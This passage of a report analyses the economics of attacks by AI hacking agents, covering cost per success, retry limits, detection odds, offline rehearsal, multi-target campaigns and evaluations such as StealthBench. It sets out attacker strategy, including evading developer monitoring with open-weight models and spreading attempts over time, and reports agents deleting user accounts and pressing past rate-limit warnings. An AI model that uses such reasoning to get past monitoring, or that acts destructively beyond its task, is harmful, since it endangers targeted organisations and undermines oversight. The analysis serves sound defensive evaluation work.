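The cost per success also depends on when the operator gives up on a run. AISI and Irregular plotted cost per success against the budget for each run on some of their hardest challenges. Both curves fell at first and then rose. Very short runs hardly ever succeed, so the operator pays for many failures for each success. Very long runs waste money on agents that no longer have a chance of succeeding.

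An invented example shows how the minimum arises. Out of 100 runs, five would succeed after spending $4 each, another 15 after $8, five more after $20 and one after $50. The other 74 would never succeed.

| Limit per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 0 | $200 | undefined |
| $4 | 5 | $400 | $80 |
| $8 | 20 | $780 | $39 |
| $20 | 25 | $1,740 | $70 |
| $50 | 26 | $3,990 | $153 |

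Raising the limit from $8 to $20 adds five successes for $960, or $192 each. That is above the previous average of $39, so the average rises. A higher limit lowers the cost per success only while the additional successes cost less than the previous average.

A cost per success measured at one limit may therefore overstate what an attacker has to pay. Irregular's second challenge may be an example. If all its successful runs finished within $15, stopping the unsuccessful ones at $15 would have reduced the cost per success from $965 to about $353. Successful runs cost $7.15 on average, but some may have cost more than $15. An attacker would also need some failed runs to find the best limit.

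AISI suggests that evaluators look for the lowest point of the curve to avoid overspending. This works well for finding the price of a success, but it can understate a model's ability. In the example, the cheapest limit misses six of the 26 possible successes. If those six were the only successes on a task, the evaluator would report that the model couldn't solve it.

Single runs are fairly cheap even at generous limits. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 rounds cost less than $1 on easy challenges and up to $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. Evaluation is expensive mostly because evaluators repeat such runs across many tasks.

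### Why later successes cost more

Retrying can raise the average cost per success even when the agent, the tasks and the price of an attempt stay the same. Huang shows this with the set of tasks in which half have *p* = 0.9 and half have *p* = 0.1. Suppose each attempt costs $1. The first round solves half the tasks, at $2 per success. The second round retries only the failures, which adds 50 cents per original task and brings the share solved to 59%. The average cost per success rises to $2.54, and each success in the second round costs $5.56.

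In a third round, each success would cost $9.11 on average. As fewer easy tasks remain, the average approaches the $10 that a success on a hard task costs in every round. If every task had *p* = 0.5, a success would cost $2 in every round. Huang proves that retries never reduce the average cost per success, and that they raise it whenever tasks differ in difficulty. The proof assumes that attempts are independent, each task's *p* stays fixed and every attempt costs the same.

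In the published runs of a coding agent on 500 software bugs, allowing four attempts instead of one raised the average cost per fix from $0.70 to $1.32. The fixes added by the second attempt cost $3.02 each, those added by the third $6.96, and those added by the fourth $10.14, more than seven times the four-attempt average. Four attempts also raised the cost per success by about 24% for agents on simulated customer-service tasks, and by 77% for a larger group of coding agents.

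This doesn't change Irregular's figures for its two challenges, because the cost per success for a single target with a fixed *p* is c/p however many attempts the operator allows. But an attacker facing an unfamiliar system seldom knows *p*, and each failure makes it more likely that the system is hard. For a target drawn at random from Huang's mixed set, the chance of success falls from 50% on the first attempt to 18% after one failure and 11% after two.

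Huang's data come from coding and customer service, so the percentages may not apply to hacking. The model also assumes that an automatic check follows each attempt and that the agent learns nothing from its failures. An agent that did learn could succeed more often on later attempts, which might offset the increase.

### Success as a function of spending

METR (2026) suggests reporting the raw score when extra spending barely changes it, and a measure that includes spending when more spending raises the score a lot.

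Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, measured those returns on hacking tasks. They gave each model three runs at each of 39 CTFs from the public Cybench set, mostly with a cap of $2.10 per run. They then used the records to work out which runs would have succeeded under a cap of $0.80.

| Model | Success rate at the $2.10 cap | Gain over the $0.80 cap | Cost per successful run |
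|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 2.6 points | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.4% | 10.3 points | $0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 18.8 points | $1.06 |

The last column uses Irregular's definition. Kassianik and colleagues give figures three times as high ($1.16, $1.45 and $3.18) because they divide the cost of all three rounds by the number of tasks solved in an average round. The $94.58 total for Opus 4.8 must cover all 117 runs, because 39 runs would average $2.43 each, which is above the cap.

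Additional successes cost more for DeepSeek V4 Flash when the cap was raised. Under the lower cap, its successes cost about $0.34 each. The higher cap added 12 successes for $18.45, or $1.54 each. The model is known for cheap tokens, but it cost more per success than GPT-5.5. It used about 145 tool calls per run, while GPT-5.5 used about 21 and solved more.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per success in the comparison, about $0.14, but it solved only 9.4% of the tasks. It refused the task in 106 of its 117 runs, and a refusal costs almost nothing. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the same model solved 87.2%, although other conditions may also have changed between the two tests. A low cost per success can therefore mislead without the success rate, because the model may have solved a few easy tasks and refused the rest.

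Extra spending helped much less on a set of 31 questions about investigating an attack. Doubling the spending cap for DeepSeek V4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%. This might mean that cheaper computation helps attackers more than defenders, but one set of exercises on each side is weak evidence.

### Current prices

Help Net Security reports a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network without a planted route. Engadget puts the cost of the fastest run at about $50. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* says these costs are based on public prices, though customers paying those prices get the models with their cyber safeguards on, and AISI ran them with the safeguards off.

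GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its expected cost per success is the mean cost of a run, which could be higher than the median if a few runs were very long. Even if its true success rate were 73%, about the lowest rate consistent with those results, each success would cost only about $230 at $168 per run. In Irregular's two challenges, by contrast, failed runs make up about 99% of the cost.

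The median fell by 61% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about two months later. This supports Irregular's warning that dollar costs go out of date quickly.

The earlier prices for a range run of 100 million tokens come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. They were about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the two open models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

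These prices are per run, and a success may cost far more. Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its runs on The Last Ones, which puts its cost per success above roughly $330. Ten failures at DeepSeek's price would show only that a success costs more than about $4.60. A short series of failed runs with a very cheap model is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker could achieve with a few hundred dollars.

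### When a cheaper model wins

When two models both solve a task every time, the one that costs less per run is the better choice. On AISI's shorter tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

A weaker model can also cost less per success if its price is lower by a larger factor than its success rate. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro costs about 1/71 as much as a run with Opus, so DeepSeek costs less per success if it succeeds more than 1/71 as often. If a model at Opus's price succeeded in 70% of runs, DeepSeek would match its cost per success by succeeding in about 1%.

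Fixed costs per run reduce this advantage. If setting up and checking a run cost $5 with either model, the cheaper model would need to succeed about 5% of the time instead of 1%. At $50 per run, it would need to succeed about 27% of the time. Cheap models are therefore most attractive where success is easy to recognise and the target is easy to reset.

A low price does not make up for a missing ability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and US assessment, found that the open model Kimi K3 was far behind the newest leading models at turning flaws into working attacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading US models gained full control of the target on 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

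Even failing all 20 tasks doesn't prove that Kimi K3 could never succeed. If it had a 14% chance on each task, a single attempt at each would still produce no successes about 5% of the time. An attacker can't tell from a short record of failures whether the true chance is small, which would make many more attempts good value, or zero, which would make them a waste of money.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones range in one of ten runs, while the best publicly available closed models finished it in six and seven of ten. At exactly those rates, Kimi K3 would cost less per success than the best closed model if each of its runs cost less than a seventh as much. But one success in ten runs gives a very uncertain estimate of Kimi K3's success rate.

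GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the same range and then stalled. AISI can't tell from such a record whether a model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't sustain a long plan. More runs wouldn't help in the first case, but in the second an unusually good run might get past that step.

### What token prices leave out

Someone has to build or adapt an agent before the first attempt. The attacker also needs servers and storage. Kassianik and colleagues exclude these from their figures, along with the time people spend reviewing the results.

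Human work can easily cost more than the tokens. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that one model found a five-step attack on a test copy of AISI's research platform for under £150 in tokens. The whole project, which used several models and methods, took less than £1,000 in tokens, but it also took several teams' time over two weeks. At £50 an hour, one engineer working 80 hours would have cost £4,000.

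Attackers who use a closed model can also lose their accounts, because the developer can monitor use and ban customers. A banned attacker has to pay for a new account and may lose unfinished work. Developers can't monitor or ban people who run an open model on their own machines. A closed model can therefore cost more overall even if its token cost per success is lower.

Attackers also have to get into the network, but in AISI's ranges the agent started with access. Mathur reports that AISI lists gaining initial access, and avoiding or outpacing the defenders, among the barriers between its test results and real attacks. After a break-in, a criminal still has to sell the data or collect a ransom, and some break-ins will produce nothing worth selling.

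An attempt is worth making, in purely financial terms, if

p × V > C

where V is the average gain from a success, after the cost of turning access into money, and C is the full cost of an attempt. Dividing by *p* gives the same condition as V > C/p, so the gain from a success must exceed its expected cost.

Suppose an attempt costs $4 in tokens and $26 in everything else, and succeeds 2% of the time. If each success brings in $3,000, the expected revenue is $60 per attempt and the expected profit is $30. But if only one success in four brings in that sum and the rest bring in nothing, the expected revenue falls to $15 and the attacker loses money. Even if tokens were free, each attempt would still cost $26, so the attacker would still lose money.

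The attacker also has to pay once to build the agent, on top of the cost of each attempt. At a profit of $30 per attempt, an attacker would need 667 attempts to recover a building cost of $20,000. A spy agency may not sell anything, in which case V is whatever the information is worth to it, and that could justify a far higher cost per success than any criminal would accept.

The *p* in the condition is the chance that the next attempt will succeed, and C also includes the expected loss if an attempt gives the attacker away. Huang applies the same rule to retries, so another round is worthwhile only if a success is worth at least as much as each extra success from that round would cost. An attacker who relies on the average from earlier, easier targets will keep retrying for too long.

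## When a failed attempt changes the target or gives the attacker away

So far, this report has assumed that a failed run costs the attacker money but leaves the target unchanged. That is true when the target is a program on the attacker's own computer. On a live system, a failed run can lock an account or lead the defenders to fix the flaw and remove the attacker, which makes the next run less likely to succeed or prevents it entirely.

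### Targets that reset and targets that don't

A stateful target, such as a login page that locks accounts, keeps the effects of earlier attempts, and the attacker can't reverse them. Wei and colleagues give the example of a website that blocks an internet address after a suspicious database query. They call an environment non-stateful if the attacker can restore it or has many identical copies. This applies to an attacker who is taking apart a program on a private machine or guessing the password behind a stolen hash (a scrambled version of the password).

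Wei and colleagues studied several ways to improve an agent, some of which don't work against a stateful target. Repeating the attack requires a target that resets, and so does rewriting the agent's instructions after each failure, the method that worked best in their experiments. More rounds within a single run can still help, but the agent can't undo a bad move. The attacker can also still train the model and revise the agent's general workflow, because both happen before the attack.

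Many live systems fall somewhere between the two categories. The same server may lock an account after five wrong passwords but ignore a malformed request. Even if the server works as before, its logs may record the attempt. Whether the attacker can try again then depends more on whether anybody reads the logs than on the server itself.

### Rehearsing on a copy

An attacker may be able to retry privately before making a single attempt on the real target. Wei and colleagues describe doing this by gathering information about the target, imitating its behaviour offline and improving the agent on the imitation.

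Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of runs, and an attacker runs it 100 times on a copy of the target. The chance that at least one run succeeds is 99.4%. If there is a 60% chance that the copy matches the real system in every respect that matters, the attacker's single live attempt succeeds about 60% of the time, compared with 5% without rehearsal. The success rate of a single unrehearsed run can therefore greatly understate the risk to a live target that allows only one attempt.

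In this example, another 100 rehearsals would add almost nothing, because the chance of success is now limited by how closely the copy matches the real system. Retrying on the live target would also help less than usual. If the rehearsed attack fails because the real system has a different version or setting, it will fail again.

How accurate a copy can be depends on the target. Anyone can download a widely used program, but a company's settings, user accounts and monitoring are mostly invisible from outside. Learning about them may require contact with the live network, which defenders could notice before the attacker begins what was meant to be the only attempt. An attacker who practices on a copy without the same monitoring also can't tell whether the real defenders would notice the attack.

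The owner of a system can usually rehearse an attack more easily than an attacker can. AISI tested its own research platform on a staging version, separate from the one its researchers relied on. The flaws the models found there also affected the live version, and AISI could search for them without disrupting anyone's work.

### The limit that detection sets

Suppose each attempt on a live target has three possible outcomes. It succeeds with probability *p*. With probability *d*, the defenders catch it before it succeeds and shut the attacker out for good. Otherwise it fails and changes nothing, so the attacker can try again at the same odds. If S is the chance of ever succeeding, then

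S = p + (1 − p − d) × S

because the attacker either succeeds at once or, with probability 1 − p − d, is back at the starting point. Solving for S gives

S = p / (p + d)

Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding and a chance *d* of being detected, which ends the attack. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of success is at most *p*/(*p* + *d*). The chance of success within *k* attempts is that fraction multiplied by 1 − (1 − *p* − *d*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.10, the attacker succeeds within ten attempts 27% of the time and can never do better than 33%. Without detection, the chance would be 40% after ten attempts and would keep rising towards 100%.

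The table shows the effect of different values of *d* on an agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts.

| Chance of detection per attempt | Success within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | With unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| 1% | 38% | 83% | 83% |
| 5% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 27% | 33% | 33% |
| 30% | 14% | 14% | 14% |

Detection does more damage to attackers who rely more on repetition. A 1% chance of detection per attempt makes little difference to an attacker planning ten attempts, but it lowers the chance of success by 16 percentage points for one planning a hundred.

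The formula also covers both cases that Wei and colleagues treat separately. If *d* is zero, the attacker can retry indefinitely. If every failure ends the attack, *d* equals 1 − p and the limit is *p*, the chance of succeeding in one attempt. Most live targets probably fall between these two cases.

Detection reduces the advantage of cheap but unreliable models. On a target that resets, a model that succeeds in 1% of runs can compete with one that succeeds in 70% if its runs are cheap enough. If each run has a 10% chance of being detected, the better model eventually succeeds 88% of the time and the cheap one only 9%, however little its runs cost.

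An attacker who is caught may also lose something besides the target, such as an account or a tool that defenders can now recognise. If one attempt in ten is detected, a loss of $300 per detection cancels out an average profit of $30 per attempt.

An alert counts towards *d* only if somebody or something stops the attack in time. Evaluators would need many attempts to measure *d* well. Ten attempts without a detection are compatible with a *d* of up to 26%, by the same reasoning that applies to ten failures in a row. For an agent with *p* = 0.05, the limit could then be anywhere from 16% to 100%.

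### Two alerting systems on one network

AISI's exercise on its own platform shows how much detection can depend on the monitoring system. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. The exercise ran on a staging version of the platform with exactly the same detection systems as the live one. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and had a small sensor on the machines, identified some of the aggressive behaviour as abnormal, flagging unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to assume credentials (take on the access rights of another user or service).

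These results don't give a value for *d*, because they refer to "some" of the behaviour without giving a rate. But they suggest that *d* may be near zero on one network and substantial on another, even for the same agents.

If detection varies between networks, using an average *d* for the group would underestimate the attacker's chances. Suppose half the networks have no working detection and the other half catch 20% of attempts, for an average of 10%. With *p* = 0.05, an attacker with unlimited attempts eventually gets into all of the first half and 20% of the second, or 60% overall. Using the average *d* would give 33%.

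The attacker can also learn from not being caught. If a target is equally likely to have working detection or not, and the attacker is still free to continue after ten failures, there is a 91% chance that the target has none. Attackers who keep retrying for a long time are therefore mostly on badly monitored networks.

### Why repetition may itself raise the alarm

The formula treats *d* as constant, but repetition of an action was one of the signals in AISI's exercise. One failed attempt to use a credential may look like an ordinary mistake, but twenty in an hour probably don't. Wei and colleagues note that repeated logins can also prompt defences to adapt, for example by recording more activity. The next attempt then leaves more evidence.

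If *d* starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points with each attempt, an agent with *p* = 0.05 eventually succeeds only 23% of the time, compared with 50% if *d* stays at 5%. More than four-fifths of those successes come in the first five attempts. *d* could also fall over repeated attempts, since a security team that has dismissed the same alert many times may pay less attention to the next one.

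A failure can also reduce *p* for later attempts, even if nobody identifies the attacker. Defenders who investigate an alert may change a stolen password or patch the flaw the agent was trying to use.

Running agents in parallel favours the attacker only if they finish before the defenders act. Suppose ten agents attack the same network at once, each with *p* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.10. If the defenders respond too slowly to stop any of them, at least one succeeds 40% of the time. If one detection is enough to stop all ten before any succeeds, the chance falls to 15%, compared with 27% for ten attempts in sequence. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took more than five hours. There was no security team, but one would have had time to respond to an early alert.

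### Solving a task without giving the operation away

Most hacking tests count a success no matter how much evidence the agent leaves behind. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tested whether agents could solve a task without exposing the operation. Dawson and Wood built 14 small web-based tasks modelled on mistakes that agents had made in real security testing, and collected 771 usable runs from eight models. A panel of three language models read the full record of each run and decided by majority vote whether the agent had exposed the operation.

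The agents solved the task in 68% of runs, and in 44% of runs they solved it without being judged to have given the attacker away. No model achieved both in more than 54% of its runs.

| Model | Solved | Solved without judged exposure | Cost per solve | Cost per unexposed solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 54% | $0.72 | $1.08 |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 53% | $0.32 | $0.55 |
| GLM 5.2 | 87% | 50% | $0.31 | $0.54 |
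| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 35% | $1.12 | $2.05 |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 41% | 35% | $0.76 | $0.90 |

Counting only solves in which the agent was not exposed raises the cost per success by 50% for Opus 4.8 and by 83% for Sol. The increase is only 18% for Trinity, which solved fewer tasks but worked more carefully. Trinity was therefore cheaper than Opus per unexposed solve, although Opus was slightly cheaper when all solves are counted.

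Opus, the best model, solved the task but exposed itself in 27% of its runs, and didn't solve the task in another 19%. Dawson and Wood combine the two when they conclude that even the best model fails to operate stealthily in nearly half its runs, which is a little misleading.

The cost figures also assume that an attacker can discard an exposed success and try again. If exposure instead ends the attack, and failed runs never cause exposure, the chance of eventually getting an unexposed success is p/(p + d), where *p* is the rate of unexposed solves and *d* the rate of exposed ones. At the agents' average rates, that chance is 85% for Trinity and 66% for Opus. A weaker but more careful agent could therefore do better in a long campaign.

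These percentages illustrate the trade-off but don't predict results on any particular target, because the tasks varied so much. On one task, every run succeeded without exposure. On four others, no model ever succeeded without being exposed. Agents solved one of those four in 70% of runs but exposed themselves every time, and repetition can't help an agent that always gives itself away in the same way.

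The judges' idea of exposure is also broader than detection. In one run, Sol proved that it controlled a user database by deleting all five accounts in it, while Trinity proved this on the same task by creating a harmless test account. Somebody would surely notice the deletions, but the judges could also mark an agent down for unnecessary requests, which a real security team might never see. Dawson and Wood didn't test whether real detection tools would have caught the agents.

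The three judge models gave the same verdict on 88% of the runs, but that doesn't show the verdicts were correct. All three models were also tested as agents, and no human experts checked their verdicts. The tasks came from only 11 real incidents. The agents' instructions never mentioned stealth, so the results describe the models' default behavior, and an operator who asked for stealth might get stealthier behavior.

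Dawson and Wood also examined eight exposed runs in detail. Some agents recognised that a server was limiting their requests but treated the limit as an obstacle, where a careful human might have stopped. In another run, Sol altered an existing project after it already had the flag. These eight runs can't show how common such mistakes are, because Dawson and Wood chose them for their revealing reasoning. But an agent that responds to a warning by continuing would raise *d* within a single run.

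Irregular's evasion results barely changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which is consistent with models improving more slowly at staying unnoticed than at breaking in. Even if only their attacking skill improves, the limit on their chance of eventual success rises. If *p* doubles from 5% to 10% while *d* stays at 10%, that limit rises from 33% to 50%.

### Ranges with active defenders

A range with a working defender can measure what happens after an alert. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent attack the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders could tighten security settings, watch for intrusions and respond to them during the attack.

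On two of the networks, with 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag without a defender and none against the most effective defence. In a military intelligence scenario, it took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. The defence only partly worked on a simulated company network, where the attacker progressed about a third as fast and took over 45% fewer machines.

The difference between detecting an attack and stopping it was clearest on that company network. A smaller defending model noticed the attacker ten times faster than the leading model and removed malicious software that the leading model had left in place. But it didn't change the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out. The attacker gained control of 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

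The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detection, because the defending agents also closed weaknesses. On the networks with 6 and 30 machines, where each session lasted an hour, the leading model finished its first round of fixes in 4 to 15 minutes. Some of the attacker's failures may therefore have come from a lower *p* rather than a higher *d*. The lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which builds such agents and so has an interest in showing that they work.

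*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, most of which are not part of any attack route. Some networks have honeypots or antivirus software, and some have a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, completing 32% of the tasks inside these networks in an average run.

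The agents could sometimes recover after antivirus software removed one of their files, but they triggered honeypots repeatedly and left warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues conclude that a real defender might have been able to follow their path, and that it is still hard for these agents to operate stealthily and with discipline.

GPT-5.5's score rises from 32% to 44% on pass@3, but the evaluation software reset each network between runs, including networks with a simulated defender. On a real network, the second run might face a security team that had just dealt with the first. The 12-point gain therefore reflects three attempts that each start on a freshly reset network, and could greatly overstate the gain from three attempts on a network that isn't reset.

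### Whether a capable security team would notice

Irregular and the British agencies emphasise different sides of this problem. Irregular expects failure to have few consequences for attackers who go after many targets, and adds that comprehensive monitoring can cost more than attacking. For poorly defended organisations, this implies that *d* is close to zero and that retrying works almost as well as it would on a private copy.

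AISI's range results can't show whether the same holds for well-defended organisations, because neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had a security team. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC as saying the models' success on Zero Energy provided no evidence that they "could evade a capable security operations team". ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial* reports that the NCSC thinks defenders could detect such attacks if they respond in time.

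The two positions are compatible because they concern different networks, and Irregular makes an exception for sensitive targets. It is also easy to read too much into the NCSC's statement, since a test without a security team gives no evidence about whether a team would have caught the agents. AISI's cloud exercise partly supports both positions, because one monitoring system detected nothing and another detected the repetition.

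Much of the NCSC's advice, as Help Net Security reports it, would lower *p* or raise *d* in the formula. Removing systems from the internet and patching flaws within hours lower *p*. Continuous monitoring raises *d* if the organisation can also isolate the affected machines quickly. Patching also protects against attackers nobody has noticed.

### Detection by the model's developer

An attacker who uses a closed model has to send every request through someone else's servers, so the model's developer also has a chance to notice the attack. This matters most when the attacker rehearses repeatedly on a private copy of the target, because the developer can see those attempts and the target's owner can't.

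Suppose each rehearsal has a 5% chance of producing a working attack and a 2% chance of leading the developer to close the attacker's account. If the attacker can't get another account, the chance of ever finding a working attack is at most 71%. If there is a 60% chance that the copy matches the real system, this lowers the single live attempt's chance of success from 60% to 43%. During a live attack, either the target or the developer can detect the attacker. If the target catches 10% of attempts and the developer another 5%, an agent with *p* = 0.05 has at most a 25% chance of ever succeeding.

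Developers also try to prevent misuse. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that safeguards and monitoring are barriers to using the capabilities seen in its tests for real attacks. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, OpenAI says the public version of the model has stricter limits than the one AISI tested, and that users need separate verification for its cybersecurity functions.

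Such safeguards interfered with several of the evaluations. When Dawson and Wood first tried to test GPT-5.6 Sol through an intermediary service, a content filter intermittently blocked their instructions, and in 50 of 70 runs the agent did nothing. They later got results through OpenAI's programme for verified security users. Claude Opus 5 refused every time. Liu and colleagues had to leave out 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 declined to continue.

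If a filter blocks some runs at random and nothing else happens, it only lowers *p*, and more attempts can make up for it. If the developer also reviews the blocked requests and closes the account, the filter adds to *d* as well. None of these benchmarks measures how often developers catch real attackers, so how much it adds is unknown.

An attacker who runs an open-weight model (one anyone can download) on private machines avoids this kind of detection. Rehearsals on a copy of the target then have a *d* of zero, and only the live target's defenders can limit the number of attempts.

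How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Help Net Security reports that Haigh estimates the lag at four to six months, so he expects open models comparable to Astra in hacking during 2027. That forecast assumes the gap stays about the same. AISI found a gap of six to ten months in 2025 and a narrower one since, but it warned that the newer figure doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

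## Many targets, and how the supply runs out

An attacker who doesn't care which organisation to rob has no need to keep returning to one that may have noticed the first attempt. The agent can make a single attempt on each of many targets instead. The expected number of break-ins is then

N × q × p

where N is the number of targets, q is the share of them with a weakness that the agent can exploit, and *p* is the chance that one run succeeds against a target with such a weakness. With 1,000 targets, q = 10% and *p* = 30%, the attacker can expect 30 break-ins, or one for every 33 attempts. A perfectly reliable agent would get into all 100 vulnerable targets. To get into more than 100, the attacker needs more targets or an agent that can exploit a wider range of weaknesses.

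### Targets that share the same software

The formula gives an average, and a single campaign can be far from it. Many organisations run the same products with the same settings, so they tend to be vulnerable or safe together. Suppose all 1,000 targets use one product, and there is a 10% chance that the agent can exploit a weakness in it. The expected number of break-ins is still 30, but the attacker gets about 300 one time in ten and none otherwise. If the targets' weaknesses were independent of each other, a campaign of 1,000 attempts would almost always produce at least one break-in.

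Shared software also makes each failure more informative. After ten failures in a row against that product, the chance that it has the weakness falls from 10% to 0.3%, and the attacker can drop it without trying the other 990 targets. An attacker who follows this rule makes fewer than four attempts per break-in on average, compared with 33 when weaknesses are independent. Most such campaigns still produce no break-ins, but they end after ten attempts.

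A successful attack also shows the attacker what to try on other targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal, tracked as GTG-50020, who found one route that worked and repeated it, with small changes, against about thirty AI companies in four days. Anthropic doesn't state how many of them the criminal got into.

### What a second pass yields

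Suppose the attacker with 1,000 independent targets retries the ones the agent failed to breach. The agent is as good as before, but vulnerable targets are now scarcer among them.

| Pass | Targets left | Still vulnerable | Expected break-ins | Attempts per break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 33 |
| 2 | 970 | 70 | 21 | 46 |
| 3 | 949 | 49 | 15 | 65 |
| 4 | 934 | 34 | 10 | 91 |

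By the tenth pass, the agent makes about 750 attempts for each break-in, nearly all of them on the 900 targets it could never have entered. The cost of retries rises in Huang's work for the same reason.

Fresh targets of the same kind would still take only 33 attempts per break-in. At $4 per attempt, that is about $133, compared with $185 in the second pass. Retrying old targets is therefore worthwhile only if finding a fresh one costs more than about $1.54. An attacker who will accept any company on the internet can probably find one for less, and so should keep choosing new targets. An attacker interested only in the banks of one small country will soon run out of new ones.

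### Persistence against one organisation

An attacker who wants one particular organisation usually doesn't know whether it is vulnerable, and every failure makes that less likely. After k failures, the chance is

q(1 − p)^k / (q(1 − p)^k + 1 − q)

The numerator is the chance that the target is vulnerable and the agent has failed *k* times. The denominator adds the chance that the target is not vulnerable. With the same *q* and *p*, the chance that the target is vulnerable starts at 10% and falls to 7.2% after one failure, 3.7% after three and 0.3% after ten.

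The attacker's chance of ever getting in is therefore at most 10%, even with unlimited attempts and no detection. Applying the repeated-attempts formula to the campaign's average success rate of 3% would wrongly give 95% after 100 attempts.

Spreading attempts over time helps when something changes between them, such as when someone discovers a new flaw, an administrator makes a mistake or a better model is released. Suppose an organisation has a 5% chance each month of acquiring a weakness, which it fixes by the end of the month. Sixty attempts on a single day would have at most a 5% chance of success. The same sixty attempts spread over a year, five a month, would have about a 40% chance if *p* is 30%. An attacker who spreads out attempts is therefore much more dangerous to a well-run organisation than one who makes them all at once, at least until someone notices the repeated attempts.

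### Why cheap attempts don't make every target profitable

Economists of cybercrime studied a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) argues that criminals who target ordinary internet users have costs and limited gains, and must make a profit on average. They therefore need either an attack whose costs scale well or an efficient way to find worthwhile victims in a large population. Many technically possible attacks never become a business, so Herley objects to the traditional view that a system must withstand every possible attack.

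*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank account that opens to anyone who knows the name of the owner's dog. An attacker may occasionally gain money by knowing the name, but finding the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Suppose the search costs 10 cents per person and one person in 10,000 has such an account with $500 in it. The attacker gets an average of 5 cents per person, which is a loss at 10 cents per search but would be a profit at one cent.

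AI agents may cause that kind of fall in price. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims, from targeted ones, which require effort for each victim. An agent run is somewhere between the two, because each target requires separate work, but that work costs a few dollars of computation instead of a specialist's time. Anthropic concludes that automation lowers attackers' costs while leaving the possible gains much the same, and so makes "previously marginal targets viable".

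Herley's constraint still applies. A campaign against many targets is profitable only if q × p × V > C, where V is the average gain from a break-in and C is the full cost of an attempt. With C at $30, q at 10% and p at 30%, the average break-in has to bring in more than $1,000. If only 1% of targets are vulnerable, it has to bring in more than $10,000. Cutting the cost of an attempt to a tenth would only offset a tenfold drop in the share of vulnerable targets.

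A cheap way to select targets can save an attacker more money than a cheaper agent. Suppose a simple scan costs 10 cents per target and flags all 100 vulnerable targets and 100 of the other 900. The attacker then pays $100 for scanning and $6,000 for 200 attempts at $30 each, or about $203 for each of the 30 break-ins, compared with $1,000 each without the scan.

Criminals work this way. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* describes a server, found in April 2026, from which an operator had scanned millions of internet-facing systems for one known flaw and broken into more than 900. The scanner was conventional software that the operator maintained and improved with Claude Code. After a break-in, the operator checked what the stolen data was worth and did further work mainly on financial, cryptocurrency and retail firms. If "millions" means at least two million, the success rate was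 around one in 2,000 or lower. At $30 per attempt, that rate would be ruinous, but scanning one more system costs almost nothing.

### Agents that have to choose where to look

An experiment suggests that agents using models from 2025 were poor at doing their own selecting. For *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, Irregular and the research arm of the cloud security company Wiz built ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real case and a flag that could be obtained by exploiting it. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

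When Wiz Research and Irregular pointed an agent at one site, every model solved the same nine challenges. Six cost less than $1 per success, including failed runs, and three cost between $1 and $10. On those three, the models succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs, and each run cost about $2. The researchers count such challenges as solved because four or five runs will probably find the flag and, in their judgement, are unlikely to set off alarms, though the test had no defenders.

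The researchers then gave the agents only the domain that hosted all the challenges and asked them to find flaws. The agents often found several flags in one run, but they no longer solved all nine challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They switched between sites, tested superficial problems and seldom investigated a promising lead fully. A human tester, by contrast, narrowed the search as interesting signs appeared.

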